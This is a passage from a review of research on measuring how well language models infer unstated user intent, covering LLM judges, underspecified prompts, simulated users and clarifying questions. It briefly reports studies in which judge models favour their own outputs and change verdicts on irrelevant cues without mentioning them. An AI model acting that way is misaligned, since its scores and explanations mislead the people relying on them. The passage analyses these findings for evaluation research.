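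GPT-5.4 passed 33.8 percent of the conversations according to the strictest judge and 58.6 percent according to the most lenient. All five judges ranked it first, so a large lead can hold across judges even when the pass rate varies, though a smaller lead may not. Two judges ranked the older GPT-5 above the small, newer GPT-5.4-nano and three ranked it below, so whether the newer model looked like an improvement depended on the judge. Laskar and colleagues had no human verdicts to show which judge was right.

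Judges may also favour their own outputs. In Peng (2026), *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, DeepSeek-V3 scored outputs from three models, including itself, on how well they served the user's goal. It gave its own outputs between 4.92 and 5 out of 5, depending on the type of prompt, and the other two models' outputs between 3.67 and 4.48. DeepSeek-V3's outputs may really have been better. Either way, scores this close to the maximum leave little room to measure improvement.

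A judge's explanation does not settle doubts about its verdict, because it may leave out something that influenced the verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes an experiment that added irrelevant cues, such as a claim about a text's source, to comparisons. Judges often changed their verdicts without mentioning the cue.

Some studies report much better agreement. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four judges scored answers to incomplete questions about images, and their agreement was 0.867 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The sample contained equal numbers of answers from each part of the scoring range, which makes agreement easier than when most answers are of similar quality. The judges also came from only two developers. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of personalised phone assistants, found that an LLM judge and people agreed 95.7 percent of the time on single criteria, with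 a kappa of 0.89. In the study of satisfaction with conversations, the kappa between judges and people was only 0.337. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that judges are more dependable when someone else has already set the criteria.

Deciding what to look for is the hard part. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that tailors reports to a scientist's own papers. The assistant did well in tests with simulated users and LLM judges. When 21 real users tried it in 90-minute interviews, they were satisfied with 73 percent of what it produced, but they identified nine kinds of error that the tests had missed, such as overstating what a user knew or suggesting additions that strayed from the question.

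Balepur and colleagues then asked LLM judges to predict the users' ratings. The judges never did better than always guessing the most common rating. Researchers seldom run this kind of check. Only two of 31 papers on personalisation at a leading 2025 conference on language technology tested their systems with real end users.

Checking a judge against human raters also goes wrong if the raters must choose one answer when several are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) showed this with ratings of toxic comments in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. The usual method, which treats one human answer as correct, selected a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one they selected by allowing for several acceptable answers. They recommend asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable. The study did not cover intent-fidelity, but an underspecified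 instruction creates the same difficulty.

### Full marks for a partial match

A checklist replaces the question "Is this what they wanted?" with smaller questions that people and judges find easier to answer. But if it contains only stated requirements, vague prompts lead to higher scores. In Peng's experiment with three models, all 180 outputs from short prompts scored a perfect 5 for keeping to the user's constraints, because the prompts contained no constraints. Outputs from detailed prompts had constraints to meet and averaged 4.47, even though they may have served the user better.

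One way round this is to write a full brief, hide part of it from the model and score the output against the whole brief. Peng did this in the study that separates structural recovery from intent fidelity. The study used 30 briefs on travel, business and technical topics, each covering eight dimensions of intent: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much, and how it should feel. Models received either the full brief or a version with one dimension other than "what" removed. Six models answered in Chinese, and three of them also answered in English and Japanese, producing 2,880 outputs in total.

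DeepSeek-V3, itself one of the six models, judged all of the outputs. It gave each a *holistic score* from 1 to 5 for the whole output. It then checked, for each dimension, whether the output addressed it at all and whether the content matched the full brief. The second check produced a fidelity score between 0 and 1.

Of all the Chinese outputs, 84.7 percent got a perfect holistic score of 5, and 25.7 percent got a 5 despite a fidelity score below 0.8. The same combination occurred in 58.6 percent of the 634 English outputs that had both scores. One business analysis got a 5 although it used neither of the two methods required by the full brief. Peng had removed the methods from the prompt, so the model had no information about that requirement.

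Two people rated 60 of the outputs to check whether the perfect scores were deserved. Peng highlights 25 outputs that had low fidelity but received a perfect holistic score of 5 from the judge. The raters gave these an average of 3.12.

| Outputs | Number | Rater A | Rater B | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect holistic score, low fidelity | 25 | 3.04 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Perfect holistic score, high fidelity | 15 | 3.67 | 4.13 | 5.00 |
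| Written from the full brief | 10 | 4.20 | 3.60 | 4.90 |
| Holistic score of 3 or less | 10 | 2.40 | 3.60 | 3.00 |

The gap of 1.88 points overstates what the judge missed, because the judge was also about a point more generous than the raters when fidelity was high or the model had the full brief. Missing intent might therefore explain somewhat less than a point of the gap. The judge may also have had less information than the raters, because Peng disclosed information to it in stages and asked for the holistic score first. An output can deserve a 5 when scored against the prompt the model received and a lower mark when scored against the full brief.

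The human scores are weak evidence. Both raters were research collaborators, and one already knew the eight-dimension scheme. Their agreement on the holistic score was no better than chance (kappa = 0.006). Rater B gave outputs written from the full brief the same average score as the outputs the judge had marked lowest.

Peng argues that fidelity scores are more trustworthy because the two raters' fidelity scores had a rank correlation of 0.478. That figure is not comparable with the kappa, which counts only exact matches, while a rank correlation also gives credit for a similar ordering. The judge's fidelity scores also correlated better with the raters' (0.695) than its holistic scores did (0.251). That comparison is uneven too, because 49 of the 60 outputs had a holistic score of 5, which left little variation for the judge's ranking to match.

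#### What removing a dimension did

In Peng's results, removing a dimension lowered structural coverage in 78 to 89 percent of comparisons, depending on the language, but lowered the fidelity score in only 0 to 22 percent. This pattern is the opposite of what we should see if, as Peng concludes, models respond to a missing dimension with "shallow compensation", filling the gap with generic content that does not match what the user wanted. In that case, outputs should still address the missing dimension, so fidelity would fall while structural coverage stayed about the same.

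A more natural reading is that models often left the missing topic out and the fidelity score did not reflect the loss. Other figures in the study support this. After one of the eight dimensions was removed, the score rose by an average of 0.118 in 795 cases and fell by an average of 0.061 in the other 1,725. Over all 2,520 cases, the average fall was less than 0.005, so the score is a poor detector of missing intent.

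*Intent Signal Theory* relies on the finding that 68.5 percent of cases are private, which has the same problem. Peng counts a case as public, meaning that the model could supply the missing detail, if the fidelity score is at least 0.7 after the detail is removed. But if all eight dimensions counted equally, an output could miss one completely, match the other seven and still score 0.875. Two language models that judged which details were predictable from the task alone mostly disagreed with Peng's classification. They considered the location details of travel briefs predictable in 10 percent of cases, whereas Peng's rule counted 85 percent as public.

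The study's result on capability depends on this classification. Peng ranked the six models by nominal capability and found almost no correlation (-0.029) between that ranking and how often the models recovered a missing dimension. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship. The ranking is also doubtful. It places GPT-4o in the top tier and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the bottom one, although Gemini 2.5 Pro does better on most standard benchmarks. Peng also reports that more capable models produced somewhat fewer outputs with perfect holistic scores but low fidelity, which suggests that capability helps.

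The briefs are another weakness, because it is not clear that they describe anyone's intent. Peng co-founded a company that makes software for writing structured prompts, as the paper discloses, and that software generated the sample brief in the paper. The brief asks for a guide to New York for first-time and returning tourists, including solo travellers, couples, families with older children and small groups of friends, so almost any tourist guide to the city would suit the audience it specifies.

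The study shows that a holistic score can be useless for comparing models. When more than four in five outputs get full marks, one model can be much more faithful than another without scoring noticeably higher.

### Automatic tests and fidelity probes

An automatic test gives the same result every time, but it can check only what its author managed to express in code. Laskar and colleagues also ran a program that checked whether each customer-support model had used the required tools, recovered from calls to unavailable ones and ended the conversation. Ministral-8B, a small model, passed 86.8 percent of these checks. The LLM judges, which also assessed whether it had solved the customer's problem and followed company policy, passed it only 10.8 percent of the time on average.

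Turning a requirement into code can also change its meaning. In Shankar and colleagues' study, two practitioners wanted no hashtags in the output, and the software generated a test for each that searched for the # symbol. The test suited one of them, who wanted "Nike" listed without the symbol. The other wanted names that appeared as hashtags left out entirely, so an output could pass the test and still be wrong.

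In *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026) combine features of a test and a judge to check whether a written specification accurately describes an existing program. The standard is therefore the program's code, not what someone wanted the program to do. A *fidelity probe* is a question about what the program does, such as which discount applies to an order of exactly 1,000, with a reference answer taken from the code. One call to a language model answers the question from the specification alone, and another compares that answer with the reference. The fidelity score is the share of probes on which the two answers agree. The method also distinguishes a specification that gives the wrong discount from one that gives none.

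Erata and colleagues used failed probes to guide a model as it revised specifications for 15 programs. On a separate set of 911 probes, fidelity rose from 0.587 to 0.885 after seven revisions. The size of the gain depended on which model judged it. On a subset of 785 probes, the first three revisions added 31.6 points with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 25.5 with Qwen and 27.3 with GPT-OSS. The gain was large with all three judges, so we can be fairly confident that fidelity improved.

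An expert then checked a sample of Opus's verdicts against the source code and upheld 93 of 120 on the original specifications and 109 of 120 on the final ones. Opus therefore made fewer mistakes on the better documents, and this difference in error rates can inflate or hide part of a gain. Comparing an old model with a new one has the same problem if the new model's outputs are easier to judge.

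The wording of the probes affected the fidelity score even more than the choice of judge. Erata and colleagues wrote two versions of the probes for 90 facts about the code, one using a fixed template that kept the programmers' labels and the other using ordinary business language. With the same judge and specifications, fidelity was 22.2 percent with the template and 44.4 percent with business language. Some of the rewritten probes may have changed the question as well as its wording, so neither figure is clearly correct.

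A fidelity score can also stay the same while results on individual probes change. In the seventh revision, the specifications passed 21 probes they had previously failed and failed 21 others they had previously passed, which left the score unchanged.

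## Experiments that keep the prompt fixed and change the model

The most direct way to compare two models is to give both the same incomplete prompt and check their outputs for requirements that the prompt left out. Any difference must then come from the models, their settings or chance, and repeating the runs reduces the effect of chance. Both models also have the same information about what the user wants, so the experiment compares how close each one comes to the best guess that information allows.

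An assistant scored on task completion usually gets no credit for asking a sensible question. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), compared complete instructions with versions that omitted or blurred something. When the goal was missing or unclear, the agents' completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower. But in some of the incomplete runs, the agent had paused to ask for information it needed. An agent that asks can therefore score lower than one that guesses, even if the user would rather have been asked.

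AmbiBench, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues presented in 2023, gave people and models ambiguous classification tasks. Only models that were both very large and trained on human feedback approached or exceeded human accuracy, which suggests that size helps once a model has had that training. Using DUST, a dataset they released in 2024, Frank Wildenburg and colleagues found that newer models could often identify an underspecified sentence when asked to, but showed little uncertainty when they had to interpret one. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou sent the same prompts to the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the programs themselves had become worse.

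### Sixty requirements that a prompt might leave out

Yang and colleagues collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. GPT-4o extracted some from prompts published online, generated others from possible ways an answer could fail, and derived the rest from mistakes in the outputs of smaller models. The team then kept every requirement that at least one of three people considered important. A short program or an LLM judge checked each requirement separately. In a sample, the LLM judges agreed with people 95.6 percent of the time.

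In the main experiment, each prompt stated ten of a task's twenty requirements and omitted the rest. The team varied the selection so that every requirement appeared equally often, then compared how often the models met each requirement with and without it in the prompt. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini. Omitting a requirement lowered the success rate by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and by 93.1 points in the worst case.

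The models still guessed 41.1 percent of the unstated requirements. Yang and colleagues count a requirement as "guessed" if a model's outputs meet it at least 98 percent of the time. The models guessed 70.7 percent of requirements about format, such as putting a summary at the top, probably because so many users want these things that developers train models to provide them. They guessed only 22.9 percent of conditional requirements, such as the visa reminder for the China trip.

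Developers seem to be poor at predicting what a model will do without being told. The models met 65.2 percent of the requirements taken from existing prompts even when those requirements were left unstated, so many of the developers' instructions were probably redundant.

The stronger model, o3-mini, guessed more. Its rate was 44.7 percent, about a fifth higher than Llama 3.3 70B's, which puts Llama at roughly 37 percent. Yang and colleagues think o3-mini's extra reasoning may have helped it infer what was missing. But the difference is small enough that the scoring could have affected it. The team acknowledges that LLM judges may favour models from their own family, and these two models come from different families. The 98 percent threshold is also strict, so a judge that disagrees with people on about one output in 20 can easily move a requirement across it.

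Results also depended on which prompt the team held fixed. The success rate for an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across prompts, more than twice that for a stated requirement. A test with only one prompt could therefore rank two similar models in the wrong order.

A more basic limitation is that the 60 requirements describe what somebody might want rather than what an actual user wanted. Two of the three people may have considered a given requirement unimportant. The 41.1 percent therefore measures how well the models' default behaviour matches a list of reasonable requirements, which is weaker evidence than a match with one person's intent.

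### Why stating everything also hurt

Models that miss unstated requirements may still miss some when the prompt states them all. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B met a requirement 98.7 percent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama.

Some requirements conflicted. For example, making a product description easy to skim could break other rules about its format. But models also met some requirements less often when there was no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success rate fell by 81.3 points for using analogies and examples, and Llama's fell by 63.9 points for mentioning transport options. Yang and colleagues conclude that models neglect some instructions when they have many to follow.

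Telling the model to do something it would do anyway adds nothing and takes attention away from the other instructions. The team therefore used a search program to choose which requirements to state. The program improved Llama's average performance by 3.8 percent with prompts that were 41 to 45 percent shorter, mostly by dropping requirements that the model met by default.

More detail can mislead a model in programming too. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) identifies 47 problems that at least two models solved only after the researchers made the description vaguer or less complete. No model that had solved one of these problems with the original description failed it after the change. The researchers picked these problems after seeing the results, so some of the improvements may be due to chance.

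### Newer models

Yang and colleagues tested models that are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated their experiment with models from 2026. But other recent studies have tested newer models on incomplete requests.

*What Users Leave Unsaid* used 653 real questions posted with pictures on Korean websites. One person, for example, had taken a hook off the ceiling and asked how to remove the part that was left. Each question had a checklist of points a good answer should contain. GPT-5 scored 48.0 percent, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano scored 21.2. The researchers then rewrote the questions to add the missing details, and the scores rose to 57.6 and 43.0. The gap between the two models shrank from 26.8 points to 14.6, so nearly half of GPT-5's lead seems to come from handling incomplete questions better.

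That may overstate the role of intent inference, because besides clarifying what people wanted, the rewriting put parts of the picture into words and sometimes named the video game or product shown, which helps a model that is bad at reading pictures. Smaller models didn't always benefit more, either. GPT-5 Mini gained 7.8 points, less than GPT-5's 9.6. Even with web search, GPT-5 did worse on the original questions than on the rewritten ones without search, probably because search is of limited use when a model doesn't know what the person is asking about.

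An agent can sometimes discover an unstated requirement by inspecting its environment. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simple requests to carry out on a simulated phone. If asked to "Delete old documents to free up space", for example, the agent was supposed to work out that it should keep active projects and files without a backup. It could inspect the phone but wasn't told these requirements. The best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, met every requirement for 48.3 percent of the requests.

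The low score is partly due to how Sirdeshmukh and Wetter built the test. They made scenarios harder until a model failed, and discarded any that all the leading models passed. But they also kept a scenario only if at least one leading model had passed it, so the necessary information was available, and the failures cannot all be blamed on requests that were impossible to interpret.

In other tests, the agent may have no way to find the missing detail. When *AM-Bench* omitted a constraint, such as a limit on what the agent may do, or made it vague, task completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraint fell by 73.0 points. If nothing in the task hinted at the constraint, a more capable agent would have done no better. The result is still worrying because users have little reason to check an agent's work when it finishes the task.

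Some missing details matter more than others. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested agents that search the web and write reports. Removing limits on a question's scope, or making its technical terms vaguer, clearly reduced how much of the wanted content the reports covered. Removing the user's preferences usually had a smaller effect. The agents' citations stayed about as accurate when details were missing, which supports Peng's view that missing someone's intent is a separate failure from inventing facts.

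### Choosing the right intention from a list

A tester can also ask a model what someone meant without asking it to produce what they wanted. *IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) converts 49 existing datasets into multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. A question might show a message to a bank, or a citation in a scientific paper, and ask what the writer was trying to do. The table gives the average scores of 20 models on the main set of questions. A model scores 100 on a question if it picks every correct option and no others.

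| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 27.1 (3B) | 28.4 (8B) | 43.9 (70B) |
| Qwen3 | 38.1 (4B) | 37.7 (8B) | 44.2 (32B) |
| Olmo 3 | 32.6 (7B) | – | 43.3 (32B) |
| Gemma 4 | 40.5 (E2B) | 45.9 (E4B) | 49.4 (31B) |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 (nano) | 44.0 (mini) | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 51.0 (3.1 Flash-Lite) | 55.4 (3 Flash) | 59.7 (3.1 Pro) |
| Claude 4 | 46.6 (Haiku 4.5) | 50.4 (Sonnet 4.6) | 57.3 (Opus 4.7) |

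Larger models did better in every family, except that the smallest Qwen model scored slightly higher than the next size up. The developer mattered too, since Google's small Flash-Lite did as well as the full GPT-5.4. The test mostly compares sizes, so it shows little about whether a new generation of models understands people better than the last.

Yin and colleagues estimate that people would score about 81.1, but nobody took the test. They combined human scores from some of the original datasets with measures of agreement among the people who labelled the data. Only some of these measures correct for chance agreement, so the estimate is rough.

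They also made a harder set of 470 questions, on which larger models did not always score higher. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 24.7, ahead of the larger 3.1 Pro with 21.5. Seventeen of the 20 models did worse than random guessing, which would score 15.2. Low scores were to be expected from 11 of the 17, which are models that anyone can download, because Yin and colleagues had chosen only questions that all 11 got wrong at first. Choosing questions this way also tends to pick out ones whose official answer is doubtful.

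Another experiment suggests that the problem with the official answers is more general. Yin and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on other questions from the same datasets, and its score on the main set rose from 38.1 to 70.5, well above every commercial model's. The average gain across the 12 subject areas was about 26 points, but only about 6 when they excluded the tested subject area from training. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how particular datasets label intentions, so a low score may reflect unfamiliarity with the labels as much as a failure to understand people.

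Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, avoided official answers by testing consistency. If two prompts express the same wish in different words, a model that understands should respond in the same way to both. If the wish changes, so should the response. They asked five models for numerical estimates on subjects such as travel and personal finance. They changed the wish by altering a detail, such as the person's income, and changed the wording by translating the prompt through several languages and back into English. They then divided the variation in the answers into three shares:

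intent + wording + unexplained = 1

The intent share is the variance of the average answer across wishes, divided by the total variance. It was about 20 percent for the two smallest models and about 50 percent for the three larger ones. Among those three, size made little difference, and a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion. The larger models' answers also varied more with wording, although rewording the same wish should not change the answer. The measure rewards consistency, so a model that always underestimated the cost of a trip by half would not score lower for that error.

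*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) uses "fidelity" in a different sense, to mean how closely an answer matches a reference answer written by experts. In the study, 47 people rated answers from ten AI systems on this measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash deviated from the reference by 47 to 49 percent, and the other eight systems by 78 to 81 percent. Those eight included GPT-5.2, although its Pro version had the best score in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test. A good answer can differ from the reference, and the person asking might prefer it, so this large gap between developers is weak evidence of how faithfully their systems carry out intent. The study also did not compare successive generations of models.

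### Hidden goals in planning problems

Planning problems allow a stricter test because the hidden intent is an exact list of goals. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, generated 500 problems in which a robot has to do things like stack blocks or deliver packages, but knows only some of a person's goals. The model being tested is given those goals, the plan the person expects the robot to follow, the true starting situation, and the starting situation the person mistakenly believes in. It has to name all the missing goals without adding any others. The plan is a good clue, but not everything it brings about is a goal, so some problems may have no certain answer.

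None of the models asked a question without being told to. In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told them to ask questions, and a DeepSeek model with access to the goals answered. The table shows the percentage of finished problems in which two of the models then named exactly the right hidden goals.

| Type of problem | Gemma 4 26B, no questions | Gemma 4 26B, with questions | Qwen3.5 27B, no questions | Qwen3.5 27B, with questions |
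|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 18 | 55 | 27 | 35 |
| Serving snacks | 24 | 32 | 25 | 22 |
| Delivering packages | 32 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| Planetary rovers | 29 | 39 | 56 | 52 |
| Satellites | 8 | 9 | 15 | 16 |

Qwen guessed better than Gemma on every type of problem. But Gemma gained more from the answers and overtook Qwen on two types, so a ranking based on a fixed prompt may not hold when the models can ask questions. DeepSeek's answers varied in quality, though, sometimes listing the goals outright and sometimes giving false information. Qwen and Gemma are also about the same size and come from different developers, so the comparison can't show whether more capable models guess better.

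Both models also invented goals more often after asking questions. The share of answers with at least one unwanted goal rose from 17 to 33 percent for Gemma and from 11 to 36 percent for Qwen. A robot acting on such an answer would do things nobody had asked for.

### What an update can undo

Yang and colleagues used the same design to compare successive versions of one model, with three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. In most cases the newer version met a requirement at least about as often as the older one, but in 22.9 percent of cases it did worse. Many of these declines were small and some may be noise. However, the rate of meeting a requirement fell by more than 20 points for 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The judges' possible bias towards a model family matters less here, because both versions come from the same family.

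Even a minor update could have a large effect. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim, and 14 percent less likely to mention customer support. Yang and colleagues suggest that updates make models better at following instructions but also change what they do by default. Someone who wanted flowing paragraphs may have preferred the August version, but a developer who had relied on getting skimmable text without asking for it would have had to notice the change and add an instruction.

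Models may be prone to sudden changes of this kind because they often settle on a single reading of an unclear request. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on short programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. For 50 to 73 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the test, all ten programs that a model wrote for the same description behaved identically. If a new version settles on a different reading, nearly every output for that prompt will change. A developer who runs the old version several times may also not notice that the prompt is ambiguous.

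Similar problems have appeared in newer models. In a small manual comparison of Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data and that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing a list. One program that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test on one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspect that the developer changed something without announcing it, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of models that judge search results, found that newer versions misjudged some cases that older versions had judged correctly, even when the newer versions were better overall.

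Stronger models have a fairly consistent but often modest average advantage in these experiments. The difference was 7 or 8 points between Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini, and about 4 between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Peng's comparison of six models found no advantage, but was too small to rule one out. A user who depends on a particular default can lose much more than the average advantage in a single update. This happened to people who liked GPT-4o's skimmable answers and had never thought to ask for them.

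## Experiments with simulated users who can be asked

An assistant that can only guess does worse than it would in ordinary use, where it can usually ask. To test asking on a large scale, researchers replace the person with a *user simulator*, a program (usually a language model) that plays a user with a hidden intent. They take a task with a complete instruction, remove some details from the version they show the assistant, and give the simulator the complete version. The assistant can then recover the missing details by asking, and the researchers know what the simulated user wants because it is in the complete instruction.

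In a very simple version of this experiment, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) deletes words such as "black" and "leather" from a shopping request, then reveals the whole request to any agent that asks for clarification. This tests whether an agent notices that something is missing, but not how good its question is.

### Finding one task among fifteen

Dai and colleagues built a more demanding test from three existing benchmarks, covering shopping on Amazon, producing office documents and working at the command line. For each task, a language model wrote three possible opening messages. When the target is a toy excavator, for example, the vague message is "I need something to keep him busy", while the concrete one describes a small child who loves construction vehicles and soon gets bored with quiet toys.

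The simulator answers only what the assistant asks, in a sentence or two, and only from what the user has in mind at that point. A second language model, which is given the target, updates the user's wish after each turn. For example, if the assistant brings up construction toys, the user may realise that this is what they wanted. The assistant has up to 15 turns and ends the conversation when it judges that it has enough information.

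The assistant never carries out the task. Instead, after each turn and out of the simulator's sight, it ranks 15 candidates, one of which is the true task. For shopping, the other 14 are real products from an Amazon search. For the other two domains, a language model wrote 14 variants by changing details, such as the price and the deposit in a letter offering to buy a building. The main score is the normalised rank of the true task:

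normalised rank = 1 − (rank − 1) / (15 − 1)

The assistant scores 1 if it ranks the true task first and 0 if it ranks it last. Third place scores 1 − 2/14 = 0.857, and a random order averages 0.5. Dai and colleagues also report a combined score, which multiplies this normalised rank by 1.5 and subtracts 0.02 for each turn, so third place after four turns scores 1.21. Their strictest measure counts only first places.

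By that strict measure, the 14 models recovered an average of 22 percent of the intended tasks in shopping, 28 percent in office work and 32 percent at the command line when the opening message was vague. Random guessing would get 6.7 percent. The table shows the percentages for models that come in more than one size.

| Model | Shopping | Office work | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 9 | 7 |
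| GPT-5.4 mini | 11 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 22 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19 | 34 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 40 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16 | 25 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 24 | 39 | 39 |
| Average of all 14 models | 22 | 28 | 32 |

Within each model family, the largest model beat the smallest, except for Gemini on shopping. But the developer mattered about as much as size, since the smallest Qwen model did as well as the full GPT-5.4 or slightly better. Larger models were not always better at detecting their own failures. At the command line, Qwen3.5 397B was confidently wrong in 18 percent of conversations, compared with 5 percent for the 9B version.

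The concrete opening message helped a great deal in two domains, raising the average to 88 percent in office work and 78 percent at the command line. In shopping, the average rose only to 28 percent. The concrete messages for office work include exact file names and key figures, which make the true task easy to pick out. In shopping, the alternatives are real products from the same search, and a parent who wants an exciting construction toy might be just as happy with a different excavator. Some of the recommendations counted as failures in shopping may therefore be good ones.

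### How much capability explains

Dai and colleagues used these scores for the most direct test so far of whether more capable models are better at working out what someone wants. They compared each model's normalised rank with its task capability to see how much of the variation in rank could be explained by capability.

Capability explained 43 percent of the variation in how well models identified the task in office work and 50 percent at the command line. These shares correspond to correlations of about 0.66 and 0.71, so more capable models were clearly better at it. A separate component, unrelated to capability, explained another 39 percent in each domain. The remaining 18 and 11 percent is presumably noise.

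The separate component seems to be a stable trait of each model. After Dai and colleagues removed the influence of capability, models that did well in one domain still tended to do well in the others. One candidate for this trait is how soon a model stops asking questions. With vague requests, GPT-5.4 ended the conversation within about two turns in all three domains, while Qwen3.5 9B took between six and nine. But longer conversations were not enough, since the small Qwen model still often chose wrongly.

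In shopping, all 14 models were almost equally capable, yet Dai and colleagues report normalised ranks from 0.28 to 0.81, an almost threefold range. The upper figure looks like a mistake, because it equals the best *combined* score for vague shopping requests, and under the paper's formula a model with that combined score can't have an average normalised rank above 0.74. The true range is probably a little over twofold, which is still wide for models of nearly equal capability.

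The lower figure is odd too, since 0.28 is well below the 0.5 that random ordering would give. The conversations may have misled the smallest Qwen model, or it may have been bad at producing a ranking, which is a different weakness from misunderstanding the customer.

The size of the separate component is also uncertain. Dai and colleagues ran the conversations with minimal reasoning, but for office work and the command line they took capability scores from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. If the company ran the models with more reasoning, its scores overstated how capable some of them were in the conversations. Errors like this make capability look less important than it is and inflate the separate component. In office work, that component also fell just short of statistical significance. The sample was small too, with only 14 models, five of them versions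 of Qwen.

The analysis suggests that capability helps a model find out what someone wants, but that two equally capable models can still differ a lot in how well they do it. It compares models available at about the same time, so it can't show whether a developer's next model will be better at this than the last.

Training can change the result for a model of a given size. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B on simulated shopping conversations, rewarding it for ranking the right product highly. It then ranked that product first 24 percent of the time, up from 15 percent, and was confidently wrong in 19 percent of conversations, down from 53 percent.

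### Whether people ask better questions

Dai and colleagues also recruited 50 people to take the assistant's place and advise a simulated customer who gave the concrete opening message. The participants put the right product first 48 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the best model, GLM-5.1, and about 25 percent for the median model.

Dai and colleagues then showed the models the human assistants' conversations and asked them to choose the product. The median model was now right 49.5 percent of the time, and eight of the 14 models did better than the human assistants. The models could evidently interpret a good conversation, so their weakness had been in asking questions. The human assistants had drawn out information that the models' own conversations lacked, which also fits the limit on what a model can infer from a prompt alone.

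The claim that people are better than all the models is less secure. The study used only five products. One of them, a pack of dog treats, was so easy that several models identified it every time, while 13 of the 14 models never identified the travel mug. The 11-point gap between people and GLM-5.1 could also be due to chance.

People did worse than every model on the combined score, averaging 0.64 while the models ranged from 0.70 to 1.10. When people missed the right product, they often placed it far down the list, perhaps because they cared only about their first choice. The evidence about asking is stronger, because reading the human conversations improved the normalised rank of 12 of the 14 models as well as the number of first places.

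The figures also depend on the simulator. Dai and colleagues checked it by having people play the customer and describe something they had bought. Three models identified the product 41 percent of the time with these people and 42 percent with simulated customers. But people who have already bought something know exactly what they want, so the check does not cover vague wishes. GPT-5.4 also talked to these customers for 10 to 12 turns, whereas it stopped after about two when the request was vague.

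When Dai and colleagues removed the component that lets the simulated customer's wish develop gradually, GPT-5.4's combined score rose from 1.00 to 1.22. A small change in the simulated customer's behavior can therefore affect the score more than the choice between two good models.

### Coding agents that have to ask

If the agent has to do the task as well as ask questions, a test can show whether it uses the answers. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real software problems, each with tests that check the solution. GPT-4o shortened every problem description, often removing code and error messages. Agents worked in three settings: with the full description, with only the short one, or with the short one and a simulated user who had the full description. GPT-4o also played the user, giving only information from the full description and the locations of the files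 to change.

Asking the simulated user questions helped every model, in one case raising the number of solved problems by 74 percent over the short description alone. No model did as well as it had with the full description. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 reached about 80 percent of that level, DeepSeek-V2 59 percent and Llama 3.1 70B 54 percent.

The study tests both a model and its successor, which is rare in this literature. When allowed to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered only 61 percent of its performance with the full description, a far lower share than Sonnet 3.5. It still solved slightly more problems, about 42 percent compared with about 40 percent. Together, these figures imply that Sonnet 4 would solve nearly 70 percent with the full description and Sonnet 3.5 about 50 percent. The newer model was therefore much more capable when the instruction was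 complete, but hardly any better when it had to get the details from the user.

If anything, the comparison favoured the newer model, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues allowed it up to 100 steps and its predecessor up to 30. They suggest that developers' training does not prepare models to change course in response to what users tell them. Qwen 3 Coder, for example, solved 48 percent of problems when it had not asked where the relevant files were and 40 percent when it had. In the records of its work, it receives the file locations and then searches the code for them anyway. But agents may ask about files more often on hard problems, so the answers themselves may not have caused the lower rate.

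The instructions in this experiment required agents to ask questions, which they almost never did otherwise. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore ran another experiment that gave agents either a full or a short description and let them decide whether to ask. An agent that always asked or never asked would make the right decision half the time.

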